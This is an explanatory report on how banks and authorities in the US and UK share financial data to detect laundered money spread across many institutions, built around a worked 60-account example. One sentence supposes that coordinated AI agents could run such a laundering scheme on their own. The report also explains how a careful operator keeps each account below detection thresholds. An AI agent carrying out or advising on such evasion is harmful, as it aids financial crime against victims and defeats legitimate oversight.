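# Pooling financial data to detect funds spread across many institutions

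## What a single institution sees, and what it misses

Money laundering means hiding where illegal money came from, usually through a series of transactions that each look ordinary. Most countries require banks and other financial firms to check who their customers are, monitor how they use their accounts, and report suspicions to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses such reports. Each firm does this only for its own customers, an arrangement called siloed monitoring.

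When each firm monitors only its own customers, a criminal can avoid detection by using many firms at once. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, repeats estimates that launderers move 2 to 5% of global GDP each year and that authorities seize less than 1% of that. Nobody can measure either figure well, and spreading money across firms explains only part of the gap between the money laundered and the money seized. But no firm can fix that part alone, so banks, payment companies and governments have built various arrangements for pooling what they know. How much these arrangements can add depends on what a single bank already does and what it cannot see.

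### From opening an account to filing a report

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. The bank verifies the customer's identity and assesses their finances and risk, a step the industry calls "know your customer". It may also ask what the account is for. Much of the later monitoring consists of comparing what the customer does with what the bank expected based on this information.

Software does most of the comparing. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes several types. (The FFIEC is the council of US bank supervisors, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this field.) The most basic systems produce lists for staff to read, such as all cash transactions above a set amount. Rule-based systems run many filters at once and can apply stricter ones to riskier groups of customers. Adaptive systems compare an account with its own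 history or with similar customers, and flag unusual activity.

One of the manual's sample filters picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another picks out smaller cash transactions, of about $3,000, that add up to about $30,000 over 15 days. The $10,000 figure comes from a separate requirement that US banks file a currency transaction report when one person's cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in a business day. According to FFIEC, a bank must add together transactions at all its domestic branches if it knows they are by or for the same person; it does not have to include transactions at other banks.

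When a filter trips, it produces an alert for a person to review. BIS cites estimates from 2019 that 90 to 95% of alerts concern legitimate transactions. The reviewer checks the account history, the customer's file and outside sources, then either clears the alert or passes the case to someone with the authority to decide whether to report it. If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities. In the United States, this duty generally begins at $5,000. The bank does not have to prove a crime or identify which crime it might be, since that is law enforcement's job. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

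Reporting is slow. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts only when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, rather than when software flags it.

When a bank clears an alert without filing a report, it may leave little record for anyone to return to. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, issued with four banking regulators, confirmed that banks need not document a decision against filing, and need not run a separate review of a customer after filing a report. But banks that fear penalties for missing something file defensively, as BIS notes, and the surplus reports drain the resources of the public bodies that have to read them.

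### Why the bank keeps its report secret

A US bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about it, and outside a short list of exceptions it may not tell anyone else that a SAR exists. It also may not reveal that no SAR exists. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), these restrictions exist because disclosure could alert suspects, deter institutions from reporting and endanger the people who file.

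British law has an equivalent offence, tipping off, under section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. *The prevention of money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism*, the Gambling Commission's guidance for casinos, explains that a person in a regulated business commits the offence by revealing that someone has made a report, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. Part 7 of the Act, *Money Laundering* (2019), sets the maximum sentence at two years in prison.

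The secrecy covers the report but not the underlying facts. FinCEN says a US bank may discuss dates, amounts and parties with the customer or another bank, even if a knowledgeable listener could guess that a report exists. Two banks may also share the facts to prepare a joint report, and the British offence has exceptions for some disclosures between institutions.

The law leaves some room for one bank to warn another, though privacy rules limit what it may share. The harder problem is practical, because a compliance officer looking at three odd accounts does not know whether other firms hold related accounts, or which firms those are.

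### Dispersed accumulation and its neighbours

Dispersed accumulation is the gathering of a large sum through many accounts at many institutions, each holding too little to attract attention. The term describes only how the money is spread, regardless of who owns the accounts, where the money came from or what it is for. A charity with sixty local branch accounts could show the same pattern as a fraud ring.

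Structuring, also called smurfing, is splitting transactions so that each stays below a reporting threshold. Under US law, a person structures by carrying out cash transactions, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, in order to evade the currency transaction report. Amounts alone therefore do not establish structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G* gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday, and tells banks to look further before assuming the customer is structuring. Dispersed accumulation by electronic transfer falls outside the legal definition because such transfers do not trigger a currency transaction report.

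A money mule is a person who, knowingly or not, lets an account be used to receive and pass on criminal money, so the term "mule network" describes who holds the accounts. Layering means moving money through successive accounts to hide its origin, so the length of the chain matters, whereas accumulation can happen in a single step across many accounts. One scheme can involve all of these. Sixty mules might take in the money, some of it as structured cash, and then send it through layers of further accounts. But a bank's structuring rules and mule training do not by themselves cover the case where money builds up in many modest accounts.

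### Sixty accounts at twenty institutions

Suppose someone controls 60 accounts, three at each of 20 institutions, and every account receives $1,000 a week for eight weeks, or $8,000 in all. Each institution sees 24 payments totaling $24,000, out of $480,000 across all 20.

The table below compares one institution's share with the US thresholds and sample filters above. The cash rules matter only if the money arrives as cash. The last column assumes the case least favourable to the scheme, in which the institution knows its three accounts belong together and all three payments arrive on the same day.

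| Rule | Level at which it trips | Most that one institution sees |
|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | over $10,000 in cash in a business day | $3,000 |
| Filter for cash just under the reporting level | single transactions of $7,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Filter for small cash sums that add up | about $30,000 in 15 days | $9,000 |
| Required record of funds transfers | single transfers of $3,000 or more | $1,000 |
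| Suspicious activity report | $5,000 in total, with grounds for suspicion | $24,000, with no evident grounds |

Activity at one institution falls far short of triggering any of the first four rules. Even the full eight weeks' takings there are less than the amount the third filter requires in 15 days. The gap may widen. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, FinCEN's director has said that Treasury leaders are discussing the thresholds for both cash reports and SARs, while lawmakers from both parties press for a higher cash threshold.

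The sums in the last row, unlike those in the others, are large enough to report. The three accounts together pass $5,000 in the second week, and each account alone reaches or passes it in the fifth. But the bank has no reason to suspect anything, because a thousand dollars a week looks like a wage. Even if a bank became suspicious on the day of the fifth payment, and took its full 30 days to file, the report would go in after the eighth and last payment had arrived.

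The bank could still detect the scheme. BIS's *Project Hertha*, an experiment with the Bank of England on simulated payments, lists warning signs that have little to do with size, including round amounts, new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour, repeated dealings with the same counterparties and money that leaves soon after it arrives. If the three accounts opened in the same week, received identical round sums and sent them on within hours to one outside account, a decent adaptive system might well raise an alert. But a careful operator would use older accounts, vary the amounts and let the money sit. Three accounts in unrelated names would then give the bank almost no grounds for suspicion.

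And if one bank did notice and report its three accounts, it would have found 5% of the scheme.

Even with all 20 ledgers in one place, somebody would still have to know which 60 accounts, out of perhaps millions, to add up to reach the figure of $480,000. Identifying them requires finding patterns in the network of payments. The same problem has come up for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, including payments, with little human direction. Running 60 accounts on a steady schedule takes a person a good deal of labour and probably some accomplices, but a group of agents acting together might need neither.

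### Four things missing from the institution's view

In BIS's experiment, each bank has all the data on its own customers, across all their payment methods, but does not see the whole payment network. A bank may therefore not know who the counterparty is, where the money goes next, what accounts the same person holds elsewhere, or what other firms' investigations found.

A bank that receives a payment has checked its own customer's identity but not the payer's. It may have the payer's name and account number, but another firm holds the payer's documents, income details and history. In the example, each institution could find that all 24 of its payments came from one sender and still be unable to tell, without outside help, whether that sender was an employer or a shell company.

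A single institution also can't see the next hop, for much the same reason. It knows which account its customer pays, but not where the money goes after that. Suppose the 60 accounts pay into 20 intermediate accounts, one for each institution, and those 20 pay a single account at a twenty-first bank. Each of the original institutions sees three accounts paying one, which could be three flatmates paying rent, but can't see the later payments into the single account.

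An institution cannot see a customer's accounts elsewhere, even when its identity checks work perfectly. If one woman holds all 60 accounts in her own name, each of 20 banks can verify her passport and correctly record a customer with three accounts and a modest income. False names make this problem worse, but it exists even without them.

An institution also lacks the results of other firms' investigations, in large part because SARs are secret, whereas the other gaps come from the way ledgers are divided up. If one of the 20 institutions investigates, reports and closes its three accounts, the other 19 may hear nothing and keep theirs open. This also affects detection software, because its models learn best from confirmed cases. In BIS's simulated data, a payment system's models trained on labelled past cases found 39% of the illicit accounts, against 6% for models that only looked for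 anomalies. A bank that never learns how other firms' cases ended has fewer labelled cases to train its models on.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a detection method works. Recall is the share of illicit accounts that the method finds, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are illicit. If a method flags 100 accounts, including 45 of the 60 illicit accounts in the example, its recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and its precision is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

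Precision and recall trade off against each other. When the payment system's model in BIS's experiment flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. At a much looser setting, the model found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of the accounts it flagged were legitimate. The researchers could compute these figures because they had planted the crimes and knew where all of them were. A real bank can estimate its precision from its own reviews, with some uncertainty from cases that are never resolved, but it can't calculate its recall because nobody knows how many illicit accounts it missed.

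Precision is hard to achieve because illicit accounts are rare. BIS set 1% of its simulated accounts to be illicit, which it considers realistic. At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 accounts are illicit. A method that found half of those and wrongly flagged only 5% of the legitimate accounts would flag 50 illicit accounts and 495 legitimate ones. Its precision would be about 9%, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false, which is close to the estimates for real systems.

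For the same reason, a bank cannot solve the problem by lowering its thresholds. A rule that flagged every account with a regular income of about $1,000 a week would catch all 60 accounts in the example, a recall of 100%. But if the 20 institutions had 200,000 honest customers with similar incomes, the rule would flag them too, and its precision would be 0.03%.

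## Sharing that starts from a named suspect in the UK and the US

A search for one person with a known name, date of birth and address will usually find either that person's accounts or nothing, unlike a rule that flags every account with a certain income. Official schemes in the United Kingdom and the United States take advantage of this precision.

Investigators in the UK and the US practise lead-driven sharing, in which they already have a suspect or an account and ask financial firms for any other information about it. In discovery-driven sharing, analysts pool data from several firms and search it for people nobody has yet named as suspects.

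A lead-driven search is precise and exposes few other customers, because each firm looks up a name in its own records and shares only what matches. But it can find only what connects to that name. A discovery-driven search could in principle pick out the 60 accounts in the earlier example without a tip-off, but it would need data on a large number of innocent customers and would raise many false alarms.

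The number of accounts that can be found from one name depends on who holds them. If one woman holds all 60 in her own name, investigators can find every account at once by asking all 20 institutions about her. But if the accounts belong to 60 money mules with one each, investigators who ask about one mule will find a single account and have to follow the payments from there.

### How a case passes through the UK taskforce

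The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) began as a pilot in 2015. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the UK's lead agency against organised crime, developed it with the Home Office, the City of London Police, the trade body UK Finance and a few financial institutions.

British banks owe their customers confidentiality, so they need legal grounds to share customer information with investigators. The taskforce relies on section 7 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, which lets anyone disclose information to the NCA for the purposes of any of its functions, except members of the intelligence services, who have their own arrangements. According to the Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a call for evidence on how to improve the system, section 7 covers information going both to and from the NCA. Schedule 7 of the Act keeps certain other legal restrictions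 in force, limits how recipients may pass the information on, and makes wrongful disclosure an offence. Section 7 does not compel firms to share information, so the taskforce depends on firms volunteering to take part.

Investigators who are already looking into somebody bring the case to the taskforce's Operations Group, whose members supply information from their own records. The National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre* describes the typical case as complex and spread across several institutions and countries. The members may identify an account or a person that investigators did not know about. Investigators can then apply for court orders, and the bank can close the account. The agency credits the taskforce with contributing, directly or indirectly, to over 1,230 legal orders and the closure of over 8,100 accounts by the end of 2024.

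One such case concerned the criminals behind Reveton, the first ransomware offered as a service to less skilled offenders. The FBI and the US Secret Service were also involved. Investigators already knew about the group when they approached the taskforce. In 2023 the NCA's cyber crime unit worked with the taskforce's members and identified 11 new subjects and one new bank account. This helped investigators put suspected real names to several of the criminals, including Maksim Silnikau, a Belarusian who was later arrested in Spain and extradited to the US.

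The taskforce also turns what it learns into alerts, which describe a method of crime and go to firms across the sector. The *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, from the National Economic Crime Centre (the multi-agency body within the NCA that runs these partnerships), describes how one alert was produced. Private firms shared what they knew about criminals adding stolen card details to mobile wallet apps. The centre commissioned an alert setting out the criminals' methods so that financial institutions could detect them. A specialist on loan from the communications regulator Ofcom led the work, and trade associations and regulators contributed.

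An alert can help a bank find people whom no investigator has named. In May 2026, the National Crime Agency asked banks to look for customers whose payments suggest that they are buying livestreamed child sexual abuse overseas, as described in its *NCA launches initiative with banks to stop criminals who livestream child sexual abuse*. One offender had paid between £6.20 and £187 per request, amounts far too small to stand out by size. But each bank applies an alert only to its own customers, so an alert can expose a man whose payments all leave one account but is much less effective against a scheme in which each bank sees only three unremarkable accounts.

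### The taskforce's results

For the taskforce's tenth anniversary in July 2025, the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* reported that membership had grown from 12 partners to over 200, now including telecommunications companies, technology firms, payment processors and crypto businesses as well as banks. Over the decade, the taskforce had supported over 1,200 operations and identified over 10,000 accounts used for criminal purposes, or roughly eight per operation.

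The table sets these totals beside the National Economic Crime Centre's figures for the two most recent financial years.

| | 2015 to July 2025 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal accounts identified | over 10,000 | over 900 | 1,638 |
| New suspects identified | not given | not given | 326 |
| Arrests | over 419 | not given | 105 |
| Money | over £250 million | over £66 million | £47.2 million |
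| Alerts issued | over 100 | 11 | 13 |

The number of accounts rose by about four-fifths in the latest year, while the money fell by more than a quarter. A few large cases can probably change the money total a lot. The ten-year money figure covers assets seized or restrained, whereas the annual figures also include money that investigators had filed to recover through the civil courts, so the two are not quite comparable.

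In 2025/26 the taskforce identified about five accounts for every new suspect. The centre does not match accounts to suspects, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how many accounts one person tends to have. The centre also counts outcomes that the taskforce generated "directly or indirectly", and nobody knows how many of those investigators would have achieved without the taskforce.

### Data Fusion

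The taskforce's Operations Group works on particular investigations. Data Fusion, a newer part of the same partnership that also relies on section 7, gives one team data from several banks. The NCA and two banks first tried the idea between October 2021 and February 2022. A larger pilot with seven banks began in May 2024, and the agency announced it that July. Ridley and Cruise (2024) reported in *Seven banks share data with UK law enforcement in 'dirty money' crackdown* that the data sharing was voluntary. The NCA made the scheme permanent in July 2025, and eight banks now take part.

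The National Crime Agency says the banks provide information only on people and businesses that meet a set of markers for possible crime, and that an account must show several clear indicators to qualify. Only a very small fraction of UK accounts do. The National Economic Crime Centre says the team combines these customers' transactions with SARs, fraud reports from the public and other crime data.

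The team combines law enforcement officers with financial crime investigators and data scientists from the banks. During the 2024 pilot, it produced 338 tactical intelligence reports and eight strategic ones. Six new investigations followed, and two banks changed their transaction monitoring rules. Between July 2025 and the 2026 annual report, the permanent team sent over 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and over 50 to banks.

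Some of this work extends known cases. In one, the team developed intelligence on an organised crime group from the Western Balkans that investigators suspected of laundering cash internationally. The team identified suspects, and police arrested four people, releasing two on bail and two under investigation. The intelligence was also detailed enough for investigators to propose a separate mortgage fraud charge to prosecutors.

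The team also looks for networks that nobody has yet identified, so Data Fusion is partly discovery-driven. By July 2024 the team had found eight, which the NCA was still evaluating. It is unclear how many proved to be criminal, or whether any led to one of the six new investigations.

But this discovery is limited to customers whom a bank already had several reasons to suspect. A careful operator's 60 accounts would show too few markers to enter the pool. If a less careful operator's accounts at five of the eight banks showed enough markers, the team could see that they all paid the same person, which no single bank could see. Data Fusion should therefore work best against networks whose members each look somewhat suspicious at several of the participating banks.

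Including accounts with fewer markers would help detect careful operators, but it would also give a law enforcement agency the financial records of many more innocent people. UK data protection law requires sharing to be necessary and proportionate, and the NCA and the banks have tried to meet that standard through the entry rules.

The centre plans to add more data, analyse it with machine learning and large language models, and build similar partnerships with other sectors that move or store money. It expects Data Fusion to become a full financial intelligence service by 2027-28. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) announced £500 million over three years for a wider strategy against money laundering, which an NCA official said would help build that service. More banks and better software would improve the search, but it would still leave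 out accounts with no warning signs unless the rules for including accounts also changed.

Firms' caution may slow the expansion. In *Economic Crime Information Sharing*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament as security minister that firms often lack the confidence to share information because they fear legal challenge. The Home Office says that firms also have no standard data formats and rely on one-off arrangements with each other. It also says that technology and telecommunications companies lack some of the legal protections that banks have when sharing with other firms.

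### Section 314(a): one question for nearly 14,000 institutions

The US scheme asks many more institutions a much narrower question. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets law enforcement agencies find out, through FinCEN, which institutions have dealt with a particular suspect. Unlike the UK taskforce, it is compulsory for the institutions. (Section 314(b), its neighbour in the Act, allows institutions to share information with each other voluntarily.)

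The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017), an audit, sets out the procedure:

1. An agency sends FinCEN a request about people or organisations it suspects of terrorism or money laundering. It must give assurances that it has properly scrutinised the request, that the matter is significant and that it has exhausted other means of getting the information. It also supplies identifiers, such as a date of birth, an address and a social security number.
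2. FinCEN reviews the request and posts it on a secure website for institutions to read.
3. Each institution searches for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and transactions from the past six. The search extends to loans, funds transfers, securities accounts and safe-deposit boxes.
4. An institution that finds a match has two weeks to report it. One that finds nothing need not reply.
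5. FinCEN passes the matches to the agency. Since May 2016 it has done so every night.
6. The agency obtains the records themselves with a subpoena.

At the time of the audit, a positive response only had to confirm a match and name a contact at the institution. FinCEN required so little to reduce institutions' work and speed up their answers, but this made more work for investigators later. Some obtained a subpoena for an account, learned that the match was a single transaction, and had to prepare another subpoena. Some matches were false, such as a customer with the suspect's name but a different social security number. Such a mismatch can still be useful because, as one agency pointed out, it may mean the suspect is changing identity.

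According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests that year, covering 6,883 subjects. The requests went to 13,887 institutions and drew 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. Use of the scheme has grown considerably since fiscal years 2010 to 2012. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that FinCEN posted 711 requests in total over those three years, covering more than 8,500 subjects and producing more than 50,000 matches, or about six per subject.

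One response might cover several accounts at the same institution, a single transaction or a false match, so nine responses do not mean nine accounts. A few suspects with dozens of matches each could also raise the average. Still, an investigator who knows about a suspect's accounts at one or two banks stands to learn about several more.

The figures also show why it helps to ask every institution. If all 13,887 institutions searched for all 6,883 subjects, they made about 96 million checks, and roughly one in 1,500 produced a match. No investigator could have guessed in advance which institutions to ask, and subpoenaing them all would have been impractical.

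Some of the matches contribute to convictions. Agencies nominated 37 successfully prosecuted cases for FinCEN's annual awards in 2025, and investigators had used section 314(a) in 14 of them. Agencies presumably nominate their best work, so the share among ordinary cases may be quite different.

### Networks with no known member

Lead-driven sharing cannot find a network if nobody suspects any of its members. This limit applies to section 314(a), which requires a named subject and credible evidence against them, and to the UK taskforce's casework. It applies only partly to Data Fusion, which does not need a named suspect but does need accounts that a bank has already marked as suspicious.

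Defenders of these sharing schemes can reply that investigators need to notice only one account to start uncovering a large network. Suppose each of the 60 accounts in the example has a 2% chance of attracting an investigator's attention, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Spreading the money across more accounts makes each one less conspicuous, but it also gives investigators more chances to find one.

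This calculation makes the schemes look more effective than they are, because the chances are not independent. One operator who runs all 60 accounts in the same careful way will probably either get past all the banks or be noticed by several. The true chance of at least one lead would then be lower than 70%, perhaps much lower.

Investigators also have many reports to choose from. US institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, about 4,500 for every section 314(a) request. British firms filed 866,616 reports in the 2025 reporting year. US agencies must reserve section 314(a) requests for significant matters. They would be unlikely to make one over a report about three accounts that took in $24,000 between them, because nothing in the report would show that the accounts belonged to a $480,000 operation.

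If investigators pursue the lead, how much they find depends on where the money went. Suppose 60 mules hold the accounts, and those at each institution pay into one intermediate account there, which pays a single collector at a twenty-first bank. If investigators start with one mule, a request in her name finds only her own accounts. But subpoenas for her records and then for the intermediate account's records reveal the collector's name, and a second request can name him. Institutions search transactions as well as accounts, so each of the 20 could find his name on payments leaving its intermediate account. Further subpoenas would show which mules had paid into those accounts, so investigators who started with one mule could identify all 60.

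However, each request gives institutions two weeks to answer, and the subpoenas add more time. The whole collection lasts only eight weeks, so investigators would probably be tracing the money after it had moved on. They also could not wait too long to make a request, because institutions need only search the past six months of transactions.

The method also depends on the money coming together somewhere. If the operator left it in the 60 accounts and spent it from there, the mules might have no counterparty in common. Investigators who caught one mule would then have her accounts and her $8,000, but no second name to put in a request.

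## Bank-to-bank sharing under US Section 314(b)

Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, US financial institutions can ask or warn each other directly about possible money laundering or terrorist activity. A bank that finds a few odd accounts can therefore contact other banks before an investigator has named a suspect. A safe harbour protects institutions that meet set conditions from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer.

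### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the person running the 60 accounts at 20 institutions gets careless at one bank. Three customers there each receive the same amount every week and pass it within hours to a fourth customer, who sends the money to a collector's account at another bank. The first bank's software raises an alert, and the reviewer wonders whether customers of other banks are paying the same collector.

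A bank must register with FinCEN before it can ask other institutions for information under the safe harbour. Registration lasts one year under the federal regulation, published in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. To be protected, the bank must also take reasonable steps to check that each institution it contacts has registered, either by consulting FinCEN's list or by asking the institution.

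She then writes the request, because FinCEN provides no form and does not relay messages. *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* recommends identifying the subject precisely enough to avoid false matches, describing the suspected activity, and setting a deadline that fits the asking bank's own filing date. Berkovic wrote it for Sphinx, which sells software for this work. Her bank could also send an alert that tells other banks what it has seen without asking them for anything.

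Unlike section 314(a), section 314(b) does not oblige banks that receive a request to search their records or reply. Berkovic considers this the programme's main weakness, because banks that get no replies stop asking. He gives no data, but recipients have a clear reason not to reply, since a search takes staff time and may help only the bank that asked.

A bank may use what it learns to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to meet its other duties under the same rules. If the information makes a bank suspicious, it must file a SAR in the usual way. If the crime is ongoing, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

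The two banks may instead file a joint SAR, which they can discuss with each other. Any other SAR stays secret, so if the second bank filed one on the collector a month ago, it can tell the reviewer about his payments but cannot mention that SAR.

How much the reviewer finds depends on what she sends the other banks. If the 60 accounts belong to 60 different money mules, the names of her own three customers won't match any of the other banks' records. The collector's account number is far more useful, because each bank could search for payments to it and trace them to its own mules.

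But she can reach only registered institutions. According to an analysis Berkovic cites, over 40% of banks, credit unions and broker-dealers had registered. If eight of the 20 institutions had registered, including hers, and all of them cooperated, they would find 24 accounts that had taken in $192,000. The other 36 accounts, which had taken in $288,000, would stay hidden unless law enforcement followed up.

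### What FinCEN changed in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, FinCEN replaced its December 2020 fact sheet on section 314(b) with a new one. The table compares the old version, *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), with the new one. Its description of the new version comes from *Beyond AML*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, and *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks.

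| | December 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Covered as a crime that underlies money laundering | Covered explicitly, with mail, wire, bank, health care and securities fraud among the examples |
| Need to identify specific criminal proceeds | No | No |
| Timing | Not addressed | Real time, as the activity happens |
| Types of data | No limit; examples include video footage and IP addresses | No limit; examples also include device numbers, locations, monitoring alerts and decisions to open or close accounts |
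| Link to the recipient's customers | Not addressed | Not needed |
| SARs | Secret, apart from joint reports | Secret, apart from joint reports |

The new document also lists warning signs that banks can share, such as a newly added payee followed by a large transfer, several accounts with similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart.

FinCEN had said much of this before. In 2020 it named fraud among the crimes underlying money laundering and told banks that they could share information about attempted transactions and attempts to recruit money mules. FinCEN's *Guidance on the Scope of Permissible Information Sharing Covered by Section 314(b)* (2009) already allowed banks to share information about fraud when they suspected that a transaction involved the proceeds.

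The last change to the rules on recipients matters most for money spread across many institutions. Banks may now send information to a registered institution even if they have no reason to think it concerns that institution's customers. In the example, the reviewer does not know which banks hold the other 57 accounts, but she can send the collector's account number to every registered institution. Each can then add the number to its monitoring software and wait for a matching payment.

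Real-time sharing also helps because the scheme lasts only eight weeks, and a month-long email exchange would use up half of that time.

The new list of data also gives banks some of the information they lacked about each other's investigations. A bank can tell others that it closed an account, and why, without revealing whether it filed a SAR. Account closures are less reliable labels than convictions, but a bank could use them to train its detection models on cases from outside its own customer base.

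### Whether the safe harbour covers fraud

The statute and the regulation protect sharing about possible terrorist activity or money laundering, and neither mentions fraud. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains why FinCEN concludes that a bank may still share information about suspected fraud. Money laundering includes knowingly carrying out a transaction with the proceeds of a "specified unlawful activity" to promote that activity, and the legal definition of specified unlawful activity includes a range of fraud offences.

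Daniel Stipano, a lawyer at Davis Polk who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, doubts that FinCEN's guidance settles the matter. He told American Banker (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*) that the safe harbour covers money laundering and terrorist financing rather than fraud itself, and that no court has tested FinCEN's reading. Even where the safe harbour applies, a customer can sue over a disclosure, and the bank then has to defend itself. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

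Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, agreed that guidance is not binding in the way a law or regulation is, but he thought FinCEN's reasoning was clear enough for banks to act on. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet and then asked Congress and other agencies to remove the remaining legal uncertainty.

FinCEN's argument is strongest once stolen money has reached a mule's account, because any further transfer would involve the proceeds of a crime. It is weaker for a fraud that has not yet produced any money, such as an account application with forged documents. A court could accept the argument in the first case and reject it in the second. FinCEN has taken much the same position on fraud proceeds since 2009, through several changes of administration, so a complete reversal seems unlikely.

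A court ruling on fraud might change little for dispersed accumulation. The safe harbour requires a bank to suspect that activity may involve money laundering or terrorism. A bank that sees three people each receiving about $1,000 a week has no such suspicion, so it cannot share anything under section 314(b).

### How much institutions use it

FinCEN publishes yearly counts of registered institutions and of SARs that mention section 314(b). The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures.

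| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 7,790 | over 6,100 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions citing 314(b) in SARs | 1,300 | 1,693 | over 1,690 |
| SARs citing 314(b) | over 26,400 | 48,223 | over 65,480 |
| All SARs | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of all SARs | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Citing SARs per citing institution | 20 | 28 | 39 |

The number of SARs citing section 314(b) grew about two and a half times between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while the number of registered institutions fell from the 7,790 FinCEN counted in fiscal 2023. In the latest year, the number of institutions citing the section barely changed, so almost all the growth came from more reports per institution. A few big banks could account for much of that growth, since the ten largest filers produced about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN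 (2025).

Berkovic suggests that registrations may have dropped in 2024 because some institutions failed to renew when FinCEN moved registration to a new website. FinCEN has not explained the drop, but the partial recovery a year later fits his suggestion. Banks and credit unions mostly stayed registered. Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) put their number at 4,458 in 2023, and FinCEN counted about 4,500 in 2025.

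Money services businesses, which include money transmitters and many crypto firms, filed over a quarter of all SARs in fiscal 2025 but made up only 380 of the registered institutions, or about 5%. If an operator placed some of the 60 accounts with such firms, most section 314(b) requests would not reach those accounts.

The 1.4% figure probably understates use. FinCEN relies on institutions to mention the sharing in their reports, which it encourages but does not require. The count also leaves out exchanges that led a bank not to file, which FinCEN regards as one of the programme's benefits. Some of the growth could come from banks mentioning the sharing more consistently. The yearly figures do not measure how many criminal accounts the exchanges uncovered or how much money they stopped.

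All these figures predate the 2026 fact sheet. Since then, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, have both encouraged banks to share information, on 9 July 2026. According to Berkovic, examiners have been reluctant to criticise banks for staying out of a voluntary programme but can criticise participants for mistakes, which gives a cautious bank a reason not to join. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, leaves open whether examiners will now expect banks to take part.

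### From pairs of banks towards a pool

Sharing in pairs becomes unwieldy as the number of banks grows. Twenty banks form 190 pairs, and a reviewer at one bank who wants to ask all the others has to check 19 registrations and follow up on 19 requests.

The regulation allows institutions to share information through an association whose members are all eligible financial institutions. FinCEN clarified in 2020 that the association's operator doesn't have to be a financial institution. A compliance software company can set up and run the association, and a contract among the members is enough to create it. In *Rescission of Administrative Ruling Regarding the Participation of Associations of Financial Institutions* (2020), a letter to one such company, FinCEN confirmed that the safe harbour could protect the company, its members and its programme participants. FinCEN counted 15 registered associations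 in fiscal 2025.

An association's software could match alerts from different institutions as well as forward messages. Suppose each of the 20 institutions had a weak alert about a customer who sends money to the same collector, and each would have cleared it. If all 20 submitted their alerts to a shared platform, the software could use the collector's account number to link them. No bank would need to suspect the collector beforehand, so this would be discovery-driven sharing. The 2026 fact sheet makes such a platform easier to defend because FinCEN now lists monitoring alerts among the data that banks may share.

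The software vendor Verafin tells banks in *FinCEN's Updated 314(b) Guidance* (2026) that they can feed shared intelligence directly into their monitoring systems, but there is little independent evidence of what such systems find.

Even a busy platform of this kind would hold only what its members already found suspicious. The safe harbour does not cover sharing every customer's transactions to look for patterns, and Clyde & Co warn that sharing outside it can expose a bank to other laws, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects customers' financial privacy. If an operator were careful enough not to raise suspicion at any one bank, their accounts would never reach the platform, just as they would never reach the UK's Data Fusion team.

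Lowering the standard for information entering the pool would take some privacy from innocent customers. Since most alerts concern legitimate transactions, a pool of unreviewed alerts would mostly contain records about people who had done nothing wrong. Banks that received those records could use them when deciding whether to open or keep an account, and the safe harbour protects banks from liability for not telling the people concerned.

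### The British version

The UK has passed a law protecting firms that share information about fraud, as American banks would like Congress to do. Sections 188 and 189 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protect regulated firms from claims for breach of confidence, and from other civil claims by the customer, when they share information to tackle economic crime, which the Act defines to include fraud. Data protection law still applies.

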